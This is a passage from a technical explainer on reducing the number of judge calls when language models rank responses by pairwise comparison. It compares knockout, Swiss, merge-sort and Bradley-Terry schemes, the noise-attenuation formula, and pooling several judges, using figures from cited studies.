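If the judge prefers response A to B and B to C, it will probably prefer A to C too, so a developer can skip that comparison. This requires an adaptive scheme, which uses the verdicts so far to pick the next pair instead of fixing all the pairs in advance. The risk is that one wrong verdict also changes which pairs the scheme picks later.

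Researchers had studied this trade-off well before language models became judges. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of methods that learn from noisy comparisons, describes a knockout method for finding a response that no other would beat with a probability above 0.5 + ε. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to M/ε², where M is the number of responses, so doubling the set doubles the calls to the judge, and halving the margin ε quadruples them. A similar method for ranking the whole set needs slightly more than M log M comparisons. Both results assume that the judge's preferences contain no cycles.

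### Eight responses in three schemes

Suppose eight responses rank, from best to worst, A, B, C, D, E, F, G and H. The developer doesn't know this ranking and starts with them in the order D, G, A, F, H, B, E, C.

Merge sort builds sorted lists by merging shorter ones. To merge two lists, the judge compares the first response in each, and the winner moves to a new list. This repeats until one of the old lists is empty. In the table, the winner of each comparison comes first.

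| Stage | Comparisons | Calls | Lists afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D–G, A–F, B–H, C–E | 4 | DG, AF, BH, CE |
| 2 | A–D, D–F, F–G, B–C, C–H, E–H | 6 | ADFG, BCEH |
| 3 | A–B, B–D, C–D, D–E, E–F, F–H, G–H | 7 | ABCDEFGH |

This takes 17 calls, compared with 28 for every pair. The judge never compares A with C, for example, because A has beaten B and B has beaten C. With a luckier starting order, merge sort could finish in as few as 12 calls.

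In a knockout, or single-elimination, tournament, each loser drops out. From the same starting order, A, B, C and D win the first round, A beats D and B beats C in the second, and A beats B in the final. This takes seven calls, one for each response eliminated, and all seven are also in the merge sort. The merge sort's other ten calls are needed to rank the losers. B comes second here partly by luck. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best of eight responses reaches the final only four times in seven, because in the other draws it meets the best one earlier.

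Swiss-style rounds, which come from chess, eliminate no responses. Each round pairs responses with similar records that haven't yet met. After three rounds and 12 calls, A has three wins; B, C and D have two each; E, F and G have one each; and H has none. The usual tie-break adds up the wins of each response's opponents. With one possible set of pairings, it ties B and D and puts C behind them, so the order is roughly right but not exact.

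The number of calls grows at very different rates across the methods. The table assumes that each pair is judged in only one order, that a Swiss tournament takes about log₂ M rounds, and that merge sort begins with the least favourable starting order.

| Scheme | M = 8 | M = 16 | M = 300 | M = 1,056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 15 | 299 | 1,055 |
| Swiss rounds | 12 | 32 | 1,350 | 5,808 |
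| Merge sort | 17 | 49 | 2,189 | 9,569 |
| Every pair | 28 | 120 | 44,850 | 557,040 |

### What one wrong verdict does

Now suppose the judge makes a single mistake and prefers F to A. All four schemes include this comparison, but the damage differs.

| Scheme | Calls | Where A finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | Out in the first round |
| Swiss rounds | 12 | Level for second on wins, fourth after the tie-break |
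| Merge sort | 17 | Sixth |
| Every pair | 28 | Level for first |

In the merge sort, A is behind F in the list they share, so it can't be placed until F has been. By then B, C, D and E are already ahead, and the judge never compares A with any of them. The other seven responses stay in the right order, but the Spearman correlation with the true ranking falls from 100 to 64. When the judge compares every pair, A still wins its six other comparisons, and the correlation falls only to 99.

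The error in this example is more severe than most real ones, because a judge is less likely to misjudge the best and sixth-best responses than two similar ones. If it wrongly preferred B to A instead, merge sort would only swap those two, and the knockout would pick the second-best response. The serious risk is an occasional large mistake, such as preferring a much worse response because of its length or authoritative tone.

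### Finding the best response

A knockout is the natural choice when a developer needs only the best response. The best of eight responses has to win three matches, and mistakes in the other four don't affect whether it does. If the judge is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the best response wins with probability 0.9³, or about 73%.

One remedy is to ask for several verdicts on each match and take the majority. Three independent verdicts per match raise the probability to 92% and take 21 calls, still fewer than the 28 needed to compare every pair. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) tested this with judges trained to reason before choosing, in knockouts among 32 candidate answers to questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Taking five verdicts per match instead of one raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 77.4% to 79.7% for a judge with 32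 billion parameters, and from 66.8% to 68.2% for one with seven billion. That took 155 calls instead of 31, while comparing every pair once would take 496.

The gains are modest for five times the calls, probably because a judge that makes a mistake about a pair often repeats it. Running the knockout again with a new random draw deals with repeated mistakes better. If the judge in the example always prefers F to A but makes no other errors, A still wins 16 of every 21 random draws, because F usually loses to another response before it can meet A. Adding up the wins over several knockouts would therefore put A back on top. In simulations of sports tournaments, *The efficacy of tournament designs* (Sziklai, Biró and Csató, 2021) likewise found that comparing the same pair repeatedly was a poor use of matches.

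King of the hill, in which a current champion meets challengers one at a time, also takes M − 1 calls, but it is more fragile because the best response may have to win seven matches in a row if it goes first. *WATERFALL* (2026), a system that revises its own training rewards, used tournaments to choose among candidates. At one checkpoint, Swiss rounds picked the same top three as comparing every pair, for $8.48 instead of $15.40. King of the hill cost only $2.97 per assessment, but it needed six assessments where Swiss rounds needed two, so it cost more in total. It also produced a weaker model.

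### Putting all the responses in order

Merge sort is the main method for ranking a whole set. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, used it in PairS, the sorting method that served as a rival to written references. The simple version places the response with the higher probability first. A second version uses beam search: when a verdict is close, it keeps both possible orders and continues merging from each. It then scores each candidate order by multiplying the probabilities for neighbouring responses:

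L = P(1st beats 2nd) × P(2nd beats 3rd) × … × P(second-last beats last)

The method measures closeness by entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which peaks at 0.69 when p is 0.5. Liu and colleagues mostly set the threshold at 0.6, so the search keeps both orders when p is between about 0.29 and 0.71. At the end of each merge, the search keeps only the best order. The mistake about A and F happened in a merge of two single responses, so beam search couldn't undo it.

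The table shows Spearman correlations on SummEval, averaged over its four qualities.

| Judge | Direct score | G-Eval | Merge sort | Merge sort with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat-7B | 11.8 | 16.3 | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 27.3 | 22.5 | 27.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 33.5 | 33.3 | 31.5 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 46.3 | 46.5 | 50.8 | 51.8 |

Sorting beat both kinds of direct scoring for Llama2 and GPT-4-turbo. For the other two judges, the simple sort did worse than direct scoring, which takes only 16 calls per article. Beam search added only one point for GPT-4-turbo, probably because that judge's preferences were more consistent and the simple sort already came close to the best order.

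Liu and colleagues also found that, on SummEval's coherence ratings, the simple version of sorting typically needed about 30% as many comparisons as Elo ratings to reach a similar correlation. (Elo, the rating system used in chess, adjusts two scores after each match.) When the judge saw each pair in both orders, sorting generally did better than Elo or the win ratio did with all 240 calls.

Elo and the win ratio are weak baselines, however. Elo depends on the order in which the results arrive, and the win ratio does badly when most pairs are missing. In the experiments by Liusie and colleagues, soft Bradley-Terry reached 33.2 with Mistral-7B and 26.8 with Llama2-7B from 48 calls on randomly chosen pairs. Both figures are higher than those for PairS with models of the same name, although PairS takes up to 49 calls with a simple merge sort and can take more with beam search. The prompts and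 perhaps the model versions differed, and position bias may also explain part of the gap, since PairS used only one order. With both orders, its coherence result for Mistral-7B rose from 25.6 to 32.9. Even so, these figures are no evidence that choosing pairs adaptively beats choosing them at random and scoring them well, at least for sets of 16.

Sorting has a clearer use in large sets. On all 1,056 HANNA stories, Liu and colleagues compared three versions of PairS on coherence:

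| Version | Mistral-7B: calls | Spearman | Llama2-7B: calls | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple merge sort | 9,762 | 30.4 | 9,065 | 30.4 |
| Beam search | 24,733 | 32.0 | 24,006 | 31.1 |
| Beam search on 100 stories, then binary search | 7,571 | 29.3 | 7,438 | 29.5 |

Comparing every pair in one order would take nearly 60 times as many calls as the simple sort. The 15,000 extra calls for beam search added 1.6 points with one judge and 0.7 with the other.

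The third version ranks a sample of 100 stories and then places each of the others by binary search. The judge compares a new story with the middle one of the 100, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on. This takes about seven calls per story, so the total grows in proportion to M. The sample serves as a set of 100 references, but each story is compared with only the seven or so that are most useful for placing it.

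The result of sorting depends noticeably on the starting order. With 200 HANNA stories and Mistral-7B, ten runs from different random orders gave an average of 33.2 with a standard deviation of 3.2. Beam search reduced the standard deviation only to 2.9. On SummEval, where each result averages over 100 articles, it was 0.9. A developer with a single set to rank could run the sort twice from different orders to see how much the results differ.

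### Giving each response a score

Neither a knockout nor a sort produces scores directly. Liu and colleagues suggest converting a ranking into scores by assuming how people's ratings are distributed, so the accuracy of the scores depends on that assumption. For example, if people usually rate 10% of responses 1 and 20% of them 2, the bottom tenth of the ranking gets 1 and the next fifth gets 2.

*Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) has the judge score both responses in every match, then averages each response's scores across rounds. Every response gets a score, but half of them play only one match. To get usable scores across the range, it makes more sense to fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results and use the judge calls where the estimates are least certain. A simple win ratio would be misleading here because responses that do better face stronger opponents next.

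The usual measure for choosing such pairs is Fisher information, which is how much a result is expected to narrow down the estimates. Under Bradley-Terry, a comparison that one side should win with probability p contributes information in proportion to:

p × (1 − p)

The information a comparison gives about the difference between two responses is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one side should win 90% of the time, so an even match is nearly three times as informative. Two common criteria use this to choose the next pair. A-optimality picks the pair that most reduces the total variance of the estimates. D-optimality picks the pair that most increases the determinant of the information matrix. This is similar to the method for choosing pairs in advance, except that the matrix now depends on the results so far. *Fewer Battles, More Gain* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies both criteria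 to leaderboards of language models and reports more reliable results than existing methods in simulations and on real data.

*Inclusion Arena* (2025), a platform that ranks models through comparisons in real apps, calculates that pairing models of similar strength reduces the total variance by 37% compared with random pairing at 10,000 matches, and by 32% at a million. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of matches, a 37% reduction means that 6,300 well-chosen matches give about the same precision as 10,000 random ones. This saving is useful but much smaller than the saving from comparing a sample of pairs instead of every pair.

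The calculation leaves out position bias, which is strongest in close pairs, so if a rule favors close pairs, the judge needs to see each one in both orders, or at least in a random order. Choosing pairs by current estimates is also risky at the start, when those estimates are mostly noise. In simulations of Swiss pairing, *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) got better results on average by using random rounds for the first half of the budget.

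In *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, Haak and Schaer (2025) tested several ways of making fewer calls to the judge when measuring how slanted a text is. They simulated 1,000 texts with known scores from 1 to 1,000 and a judge that was right 80% of the time when two texts were 90 points apart. They also varied the distribution of scores and gave the judge fixed misconceptions about some of the texts. Pairing texts with similar current scores always worked better than random pairing, and Bradley-Terry always worked better than Elo.

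| Scheme | Cost in calls | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 24 rounds of pairs | 12,000 | 92 |
| Dropping settled texts after 8 rounds | 4,759 | 89 |
| Three rounds of lists of ten | 1,500 | 93 |

The second scheme drops the top fifth and bottom fifth of the remaining texts after each round, so later calls concentrate on the middle. It saved 60% of the calls and lost three points. But the first eight rounds account for 4,000 of its calls, and some of the saving would come from just stopping sooner. The baseline also compares only some of the pairs, since comparing them all would take 499,500 calls.

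In the third scheme, which isn't adaptive in the same way, the judge puts ten texts in order in one prompt. This implies 45 pairwise results, and Haak and Schaer count the prompt as five calls because it is longer. In a test of telling slanted sentences from neutral ones, using 3,673 real news sentences, GPT-5-nano scored 0.784 with three rounds of lists and 0.790 with 24 rounds of pairs. These scores are macro F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The larger GPT-5-mini scored 0.792 by labeling the sentences directly, with one call per sentence. For short texts like these, putting more texts in each prompt seems to save more than choosing pairs carefully, and direct scoring may be good enough.

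### Knockouts between whole models

A knockout works better for scoring when the competitors are models that have each answered many prompts. In *Arena-Lite*, Son, Oh and colleagues (2024) ran a separate knockout for each prompt, with a new random draw, then fitted Bradley-Terry to all the matches together. A model that lost early on one prompt could go further on the next, so the combined results ranked every model and not just the winner.

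Son and colleagues compared knockout tournaments with the usual practice of judging every model against one baseline model, in this case GPT-4-0314. They used existing answers and measured the Spearman correlation between each method's ranking and Chatbot Arena's. With 19 models and 500 prompts, the knockouts took 9,000 matches and the baseline method took 9,500.

| Judge | Baseline | Knockouts |
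|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.4 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.4 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.2 | 93.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | 59.2 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.9 | −12.4 |

Knockouts helped most with mid-sized judges and made things worse with the two smallest, which were too unreliable to use with either method. With GPT-4o, the difference was at most one point with 50 to 500 prompts, and the baseline was ahead at 250 (96.3 to 96.0).

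The knockouts differ from the baseline method in two ways: the models meet each other directly, and winners play more matches. The results don't separate these effects, so direct comparison alone could account for the gain. Nine thousand matches between randomly paired models would give each of the 171 possible pairs about 53 matches, and might do as well as the knockouts. A simulation by Son and colleagues favoured knockouts more strongly, but it models an unreliable judge by multiplying each model's true chance of winning by the judge's accuracy. The two models' chances then don't add up to 1, so the results with real judges are better evidence.

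To add one new model to an existing leaderboard, Son and colleagues tried a method similar to binary search, but comparing the new model's answers with the top model's was more reliable. A single early mistake in a binary search puts the new model in the wrong half of the leaderboard, while comparing it with a fixed opponent over hundreds of prompts averages such mistakes out.

### Tournaments inside reinforcement learning

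The number of calls matters most during training, when a judge may have to rank new answers thousands of times. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model generates a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes the better ones more likely. The judge therefore has to rank the whole group, not just pick the best answer.

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of their travel-planning model with three kinds of tournament. Each group had eight answers, and the judge saw each pair it compared in both orders. In double elimination, an answer drops out after its second loss. The seeded knockout first compares seven of the answers with the eighth, which the model generates without randomness, and uses the results to keep strong answers apart in the early rounds.

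| Ranking method | Pairs per group | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reference | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout came within 0.4 points of the full comparison using half the pairs. However, the test has only 250 requests, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly three points, and even the gap between Swiss rounds and the full comparison could be partly chance. The gap between the seeded knockout and the full comparison also varies by task. On route planning, the full comparison led 23.3% to 16.9%, but on searches for nearby places, the seeded knockout led 69.9% to 66.3%.

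Sports simulations suggest the opposite. Sziklai and colleagues found that Swiss rounds were the most accurate format, particularly for ranking all competitors, and that seeding added little unless the organiser already knew the true order unrealistically well. The training experiment used half its comparisons for seeding and also broke ties with the judge's scores from earlier matches, so its method was closer to a mixture of reference comparison and a knockout than to ordinary seeding.

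Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, repeated random knockout tournaments instead of seeding them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports. The model wrote the reports in groups of eight, Qwen2.5-72B judged the matches, and each report earned a reward based on the number of matches it won. The table gives the trained model's score on a benchmark of research reports after one and two passes through the training data.

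| Ranking method | Calls per group | Hours | Score after one pass | Score after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Every pair | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |

Two knockouts beat the full comparison at both points with half the calls. But each row comes from a single training run, and three knockouts gave the best score after one pass and the worst after two. A third knockout is unlikely to help early and harm later, and a fourth is unlikely to do the reverse. The safest reading is that a few knockouts trained the model about as well as all 28 comparisons did. Judging reports one at a time took 11.5 hours but gave an average of only 39.0 after one pass, so comparing them still seems worth the extra calls.

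Choosing each comparison from the results so far saves few calls in small groups. With four answers, comparing every pair takes six calls, while merge sort can take five. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software agents, compares every pair in groups of two to four and switches to Swiss-style rounds at five.

### Waiting for earlier verdicts

An adaptive scheme can't send all its calls at once, because each round depends on the results of the last. With 16 responses, a knockout or Swiss tournament takes four rounds, and merge sort takes up to 26, because the comparisons within each merge have to run one after another. If each call takes two seconds, merge sort could keep a chatbot user waiting for up to 52 seconds, while comparing every pair in parallel could take only two.

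The delay matters much less for a developer with many sets to rank. The 100 SummEval articles are independent, so their merge sorts can run at the same time, which keeps the hardware busy even though each sort is slow. Repeated knockouts can also run at the same time. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, four knockouts used as many judge calls as the full comparison but took less training time.

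Another answer is to choose a sorting method that allows more calls at once. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues, 2025) compared sorting methods for picking the ten most relevant of 100 documents. Heapsort needs the fewest comparisons, but each one depends on the result before it. Quicksort picks one document as a pivot, compares the others with it, separates the better ones from the worse, and repeats this within each group. All the comparisons with one pivot can run together, so the pivot works like a reference response that changes during the sort. When the judge processed two comparisons at a time, quicksort needed about 44% fewer batches than heapsort. With batches of 128, it ran 5.5 times as fast on one graphics processor and ranked the documents about equally well.

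## How much correlation each further comparison adds, and why it levels off

Suppose a judge rates long answers higher than people do. A long but mediocre answer might lose its only comparison because it happens to be paired with the best answer in the set. More comparisons correct for this unlucky pairing, because the answer is also compared with weaker ones and wins, which raises its score. But the score settles at the judge's rating of the answer, which is higher than people's rating, so past a certain point extra comparisons make the score less accurate.

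A response's score is noisy when the judge has compared it with only a few others, and this noise shrinks as comparisons are added. More comparisons don't reduce lasting disagreement, which is the gap between the scores the judge would eventually settle on and people's ratings. The judge ceiling is the correlation with human scores that a judge would reach with unlimited comparisons, when only lasting disagreement remains.

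### The attenuation formula

Let t be the average probability that a response would have after unlimited comparisons. After k comparisons, its score is t plus noise. Across the set, t has variance T. The noise in one comparison has variance E, and averaging k independent comparisons reduces this variance to E/k.

The noise is unrelated to the human ratings, so it doesn't change the covariance between scores and ratings. It only makes the scores more spread out, from a variance of T to T + E/k. Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the noise multiplies it by √(T/(T + E/k)). With c = E/T, this becomes:

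r(k) = r_max × √(k/(k + c))

Here r_max is the judge ceiling and c measures the noise. When k equals c, noise accounts for half the variance of the scores, and the correlation is 71% of the ceiling. When k is much larger than c, the correlation falls short of the ceiling by about r_max × c/(2k), so doubling the comparisons halves the gap. Each doubling adds twice as many comparisons as the last but raises the correlation by half as much. In 1904, Charles Spearman described how noise weakens correlations, an effect called attenuation.

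The formula is exact for Pearson correlation if the noise is independent and equally large for every response. It is approximate for Spearman correlation, which depends on how often the noise reverses the order of two responses.

In a small set, the opponents run out. A response can meet only M − 1 others, and once it has met them all, there is no luck left in which ones it met. The standard correction for sampling without replacement multiplies c by the factor (M − 1 − k)/(M − 2):

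r(k) = r_all × √(k/(k + c(M − 1 − k)/(M − 2)))

Here r_all is the correlation after comparing every pair. It can be slightly below the judge ceiling, because even 15 comparisons don't fully average out the judge's errors on individual pairs. With 16 responses, the factor is 0.86 for three opponents, 0.50 for eight and 0 for all 15. With 1,056 responses and 50 opponents it is 0.95, so the factor hardly matters in large sets.

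### From five comparisons to fifty

In 2024, Liusie and colleagues measured this curve on two large sets, using Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B as judges. The judges compared HANNA's 1,056 stories for coherence, complexity and surprise, and 658 multiple-choice reading questions for difficulty. For each number of comparisons, the researchers drew 20 random subsets of each judge's verdicts and averaged the results. The table shows Spearman correlations averaged over the three judges.

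| Task and scoring rule | 5 per response | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question difficulty, average probability | 33.6 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 36.4 |
| Question difficulty, soft Bradley-Terry | 35.1 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 36.4 |
| Story coherence, average probability | 38.6 | 39.8 | 40.5 | 40.8 |
| Story coherence, soft Bradley-Terry | 40.3 | 40.6 | 40.8 | 40.9 |
| Story complexity, average probability | 48.2 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 51.2 |
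| Story complexity, soft Bradley-Terry | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| Story surprise, average probability | 30.5 | 31.6 | 32.3 | 32.5 |
| Story surprise, soft Bradley-Terry | 32.2 | 32.5 | 32.7 | 32.7 |

Ten times as many comparisons add 2.5 points on average with average probability and 0.8 with soft Bradley-Terry.

One row shows how well the formula describes the levelling off. With Llama2-7B judging coherence, average probability reached 39.2, 40.3, 41.1 and 41.4. Fitting the formula to the first and last of these gives c ≈ 0.65 and a ceiling of about 41.7. (This fit is a calculation from the published figures, not one that Liusie and colleagues made.) The two middle values then serve as a test:

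| Comparisons per story | Measured | Formula | Measured gain per extra comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.2 | 39.2 (fitted) | |
| 10 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 41.4 | 41.4 (fitted) | 0.01 |
| Unlimited | | 41.7 | |

Both predictions are within 0.1 points. On the other rows for individual judges, the same procedure predicts the middle values to within about 0.2 points in 11 of the 12, and is off by up to 0.6 in the twelfth, Mistral-7B on exam questions. The predictions tend to be slightly low because random pairing gives some responses fewer opponents than the average. This lowers the correlation most when the average is only five, so the real curve starts lower and rises faster than it would under the formula.

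A c of 0.65 is surprisingly small. A response's result depends on its opponent's quality as well as its own, and the opponents vary as much as the responses because they are the same stories. Random variation in the opponents each story gets should therefore be enough to make E at least as large as T, and c at least 1. The most likely explanation is that the published counts are of pairs, not opponents per story. Each pair involves two stories, so comparing five pairs for every story in the set gives each story ten opponents. Then c is 1.3, while the ceiling and the predictions stay the same. A c of about 1 also fits the results on SummEval, where the corrected formula predicts 39.1 for FlanT5-3B with three opponents per summary, against a measured 38.4.

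Soft Bradley-Terry corrects for most of the noise that comes from which comparisons happen to be sampled. For Llama2-7B on coherence, it reached 41.3 with five comparisons and 41.6 with 50, which gives a c of only 0.08 by the same calculation. The noise depends on the scoring rule as well as the judge, and changing the rule requires no extra comparisons.

The noise also matters more when the responses are close in quality, because T is then smaller and c larger. Chhun and colleagues removed the human-written stories from HANNA before computing correlations, because those stories scored much higher than the machine-written ones and outliers can distort a correlation. Liusie and colleagues ranked all 1,056 stories together, including the human-written ones. A developer comparing several versions of one good model would probably need more than five comparisons per response to get as close to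 the ceiling, and the ceiling itself might be lower.

The formula doesn't apply in the same way when every response is compared with the same references, as in PairEval, because no response then faces easier or harder opponents than another.

### Whether 2% of the comparisons are enough

Liusie and colleagues write that with many texts, as few as 2% of the comparisons can perform similarly to the full set. They did not run the full set on either HANNA or the exam questions. The 200,000 comparisons they sampled for each are about 18% of those possible for HANNA in both orders and 46% of those possible for the exam questions. Their claim therefore assumes that the curve, which levels off within the sample, would stay flat up to the full set.

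That is an extrapolation, but a fairly safe one, because noise falls in proportion to 1/k when opponents are random, and there is no reason for a late jump. For Llama2-7B on coherence, the formula predicts that going from 50 comparisons per story to all 1,055 adds about 0.3 points with average probability, or 0.0003 points per extra comparison, and less than 0.1 points with soft Bradley-Terry. By the published count, 2% of the comparisons is about 21 per story, or about half that if the counts are of pairs. Either way, soft Bradley-Terry at 2% is within 0.3 points of its value at 50 comparisons per story on all three story qualities.

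The percentage is a poor guide for other sets, though, because the number of comparisons each response needs depends on c, not on M. Twenty opponents are about 2% of those available in a set of 1,056 and 0.2% in a set of 10,000, while in a set of 16 each response has only 15 possible opponents. Comparing 2% of the pairs in a set of 100 would give each response about two opponents, which is too few. A developer should choose a number of comparisons per response, such as ten, rather than a percentage of pairs.

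### How much of the ceiling comes from the human ratings

Unreliable human ratings also attenuate the correlation. If their reliability is R, even a judge that agreed perfectly with people's underlying opinion would reach a correlation of only √R with the ratings. In HANNA, the limit is about 53 for surprise, where reliability is 0.28, and about 75 for complexity, where it is 0.56. With soft Bradley-Terry and 50 comparisons, Llama2-13B reached 37.6 on surprise and 55.1 on complexity, which are similar fractions of those limits (71% and 74%).

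More readers would raise these limits. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of brain-based representations of meaning, uses for its own human ratings, predicts the reliability of the average of n raters from the reliability R₁ of one:

Rₙ = nR₁/(1 + (n − 1)R₁)

This has the same form as k/(k + c), with (1 − R₁)/R₁ in place of c, so the reliability of averaged human ratings also levels off as raters are added. Using six readers instead of three would raise HANNA's reliability for surprise from 0.28 to about 0.44. Llama2-13B's correlation would then rise from 37.6 to about 47, even though the judge would be no better. Going from five comparisons to 50 raised the correlation by only 0.7.

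These limits are rough. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language-model judges on occupational tasks, found a reliability of 0.093 for its human averages by occupation, which implies a maximum correlation of about 0.30. The paper cautions that this limit depends on assumptions about the errors and that the reliability estimate is uncertain. A correlation of 40 therefore doesn't show how much of the gap to 100 comes from the judge's errors.

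### Agreement with itself and agreement with people

A 2023 experiment by Liusie and colleagues separates noise in the judge's ranking from its lasting disagreement with human ratings. For each SummEval article, they drew random groups from its 16 summaries and had FlanT5-3B compare every pair within each group for coherence. They checked how often the resulting order of two summaries matched the judge's order from all 16, and how often it matched the human ratings.

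| Summaries in the group | Calls per group | Matches the judge's final order | Matches people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 84.0% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 88.3% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 12 | 90.7% | 69.7% |
| 6 | 30 | 93.7% | 70.3% |
| 8 | 56 | 95.5% | 70.6% |
| 12 | 132 | 98.0% | 70.8% |
| 16 | 240 | 100% | 70.9% |

Comparing two summaries directly gives the same result as the judge's final order 84% of the time. Comparisons with the other 14 summaries change the order in the remaining 16%, but they raise agreement with people by only 2.9 points. If both figures cover the same pairs, about 59 of every 100 changed pairs became right and 41 became wrong. Most of these pairs are close calls, where the final order is only slightly more accurate than the direct comparison.

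Going from eight summaries to 16 takes another 184 calls and adds 0.3 points of agreement with people. After all 240 calls, the judge still disagrees with people on 29% of pairs. Some of that disagreement comes from noise in the human ratings and some from the judge's errors, and further comparisons would fix neither.

### Spending the calls on a better judge

Changing the judge can raise the correlation far more than adding comparisons does, because the correlation levels off at a different value for each judge. In the 2023 experiments, replacing FlanT5-3B with FlanT5-11B raised the correlation from 12.8 to 52.4 with the same number of calls when the task was to decide which WebNLG description better matched its facts. On podcast summaries, replacing Llama2-7B with Llama2-13B raised it from 37.4 to 45.5.

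A larger model takes longer per call, so a fair test gives both models the same computing time. In the 2024 experiments, 200,000 comparisons took eight hours on a GPU with Llama2-7B and 15 hours with Llama2-13B. Ten comparisons per response by the smaller model therefore take about as long as five by the larger one. The table uses soft Bradley-Terry for both models.

| Task | Llama2-7B, 10 comparisons | Llama2-7B, 50 comparisons | Llama2-13B, 5 comparisons |
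|---|---|---|---|
| Story complexity | 48.2 | 48.3 | 54.6 |
| Story surprise | 34.3 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Story coherence | 41.4 | 41.6 | 41.3 |
| Question difficulty | 34.4 | 35.3 | 31.2 |

The larger judge is more than six points ahead on complexity, a gap the smaller one couldn't close with any number of comparisons. But the two are level on coherence, and the larger judge is worse on question difficulty, so a judge's size doesn't reliably predict how well it will do.

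Mistral-7B costs the same per call as Llama2-7B, but it reached 40.7 on question difficulty with five comparisons, while Llama2-7B reached 35.3 with 50. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* reports a similar figure, 40.4, for ChatGPT-3.5's comparisons on 658 reading questions. But on surprise, Mistral-7B never got above 26.2, more than eight points below Llama2-7B. With a limited budget, it is probably best to try several judges on a small sample with human ratings, then run the best one with five to ten comparisons per response.

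### Spending them on several judges

A developer who doesn't know which judge is best can pool several. This works because some of a judge's lasting disagreement with people is its own and some is common to all the judges. Pooling averages out the errors that are particular to one judge. If each judge has a correlation of r₁ with people, and any two judges' scores have a correlation of q with each other, then averaging J judges gives:

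r₁ × √(J/(1 + (J − 1)q))

With soft Bradley-Terry, the eight judges that Qian and colleagues tested on SummEval averaged 38.6 individually and reached 49.4 together, which implies a q of about 0.56. By the formula, two such judges would reach about 44, three about 46, and an unlimited number about 52. The estimate is rough because the judges differed widely, from 15.7 for Llama-3.2-3B to 50.4 for Gemma-2-9B. But it suggests that correlation also levels off as judges are added, at a higher value than when an average judge makes more comparisons.

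Giving judges equal votes loses some of the benefit when one judge is nearly random. BT-sigma, Qian and colleagues' weighted version, gives each judge its own scale d and predicts that response i will beat response j with probability σ((sᵢ − sⱼ)/d). A small d means that the judge's probabilities respond sharply to differences in quality. A judge whose verdicts contradict one another fits no ranking well, so it gets a large d and has less influence. The method estimates the scores s and the scales d together from the comparisons, without human ratings.

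| SummEval quality | Gemma-2-9B alone | Eight judges, equal weight | Eight judges, BT-sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 61.2 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Consistency | 44.9 | 47.9 | 47.5 |
| Fluency | 40.2 | 42.7 | 43.0 |
| Relevance | 55.3 | 53.1 | 54.2 |
| **Average** | **50.4** | **49.4** | **50.5** |
| Calls per article | 240 | 1,920 | 1,920 |

BT-sigma's advantage over equal weighting comes mostly from coherence. On average it only matches the best single judge, so it is mainly useful for avoiding a bad choice of judge. It did slightly better than a version that used human ratings to adjust each judge's probabilities (50.2).

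A developer could use eight judges with the same number of calls as exhaustive comparison with one. Each of an article's 120 pairs would go to one of the eight, chosen at random, which would compare the pair in both orders, for a total of 240 calls. Qian and colleagues did not test this, but a single judge loses only a few points when it compares only a fifth of the pairs, so splitting the calls among eight judges seems better than giving them all to one of unknown quality.

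*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about benchmarks that rank whole systems. Each judge has its own bias towards some systems, which limits the reliability of its ranking however many questions the benchmark contains. On MT-Bench, a single current judge couldn't reach a reliability of 0.8 with any number of questions, while a panel of five reached it with 30.

Pooling is also limited because BT-sigma can't detect the error when most of the judges are consistent but share a bias, such as a preference for longer responses. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this as a basic limitation of any method without human ratings.

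### Spending them on repeated answers

Another option is to ask the judge the same question repeatedly. For pairwise comparison, this is nearly always worse than meeting a new opponent. Suppose the judge asks m times about each of k pairs. Let A be the noise that comes from which opponents a response meets, and B the noise from the judge's randomness. The noise in the average is then:

(A + B/m)/k

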